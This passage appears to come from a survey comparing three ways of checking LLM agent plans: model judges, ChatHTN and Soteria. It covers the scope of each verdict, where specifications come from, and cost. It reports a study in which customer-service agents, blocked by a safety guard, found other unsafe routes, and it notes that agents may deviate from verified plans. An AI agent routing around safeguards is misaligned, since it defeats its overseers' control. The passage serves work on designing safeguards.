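The three methods also differ in how many runs a verdict covers. A judge's verdict applies only to the run that just happened. *ChatHTN* verifies one plan from one starting state, although a learned method is meant to work in every state where its preconditions hold. Soteria's proof covers all paths through the plan and every result the tool contracts allow, so it comes closest to what a user needs when approving a step without knowing which sub-steps will follow. But the proof is about the plan, and the agent may deviate from it, so a separate monitor has to check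 the actual run.

The source of the specification affects what happens when it is wrong. When a judge checks a step, the planning model has typically written the subgoal, and the judge interprets whatever the subgoal leaves unclear, which it can do differently from one run to the next. In the *ChatHTN* experiments, people wrote the task effects and the actions. If they declare too few effects, plans that fail only on the missing effects pass. If they declare too many, the planner finds no plan, which at least draws attention to the mistake. In Soteria, a formula that is too weak also lets bad calls through, and a user may trust the result more because a theorem prover has approved it. A formula that is too strict blocks legitimate calls and can leave the agent unable to continue.

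Blocking can do harm even when the formulas are right. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Soteria's developers designed the flowchart to prevent this by giving a blocked agent a permitted way forward. Their retail results suggest that this often works, at least where people have written down the procedures.

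The judge takes the least work to set up. Wang and colleagues paid about 82 cents to judge a whole recorded run, with an average of nine subgoals, using their best model and 5 cents using their smallest. Judging live, after every subgoal, may cost more. The *ChatHTN* experiments cost about $30 per domain in model calls, but someone first had to write out the actions and task effects by hand. Soteria needs a few hours of specification work per domain and then extra planning for every request. With GPT-5.4 mini, it raised the cost of an airline task from 3.1 to 12.5 cents because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the single-request Toolathlon tasks, it sometimes cost less than an unguarded agent (43 cents against 97 for Opus 4.6).

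Ordinary travel sites have no table of actions or tool contracts, and their owners can change a button overnight. The model judge is the only one of the three checks that can run there today, and it is also the most likely to accept the travel credit.
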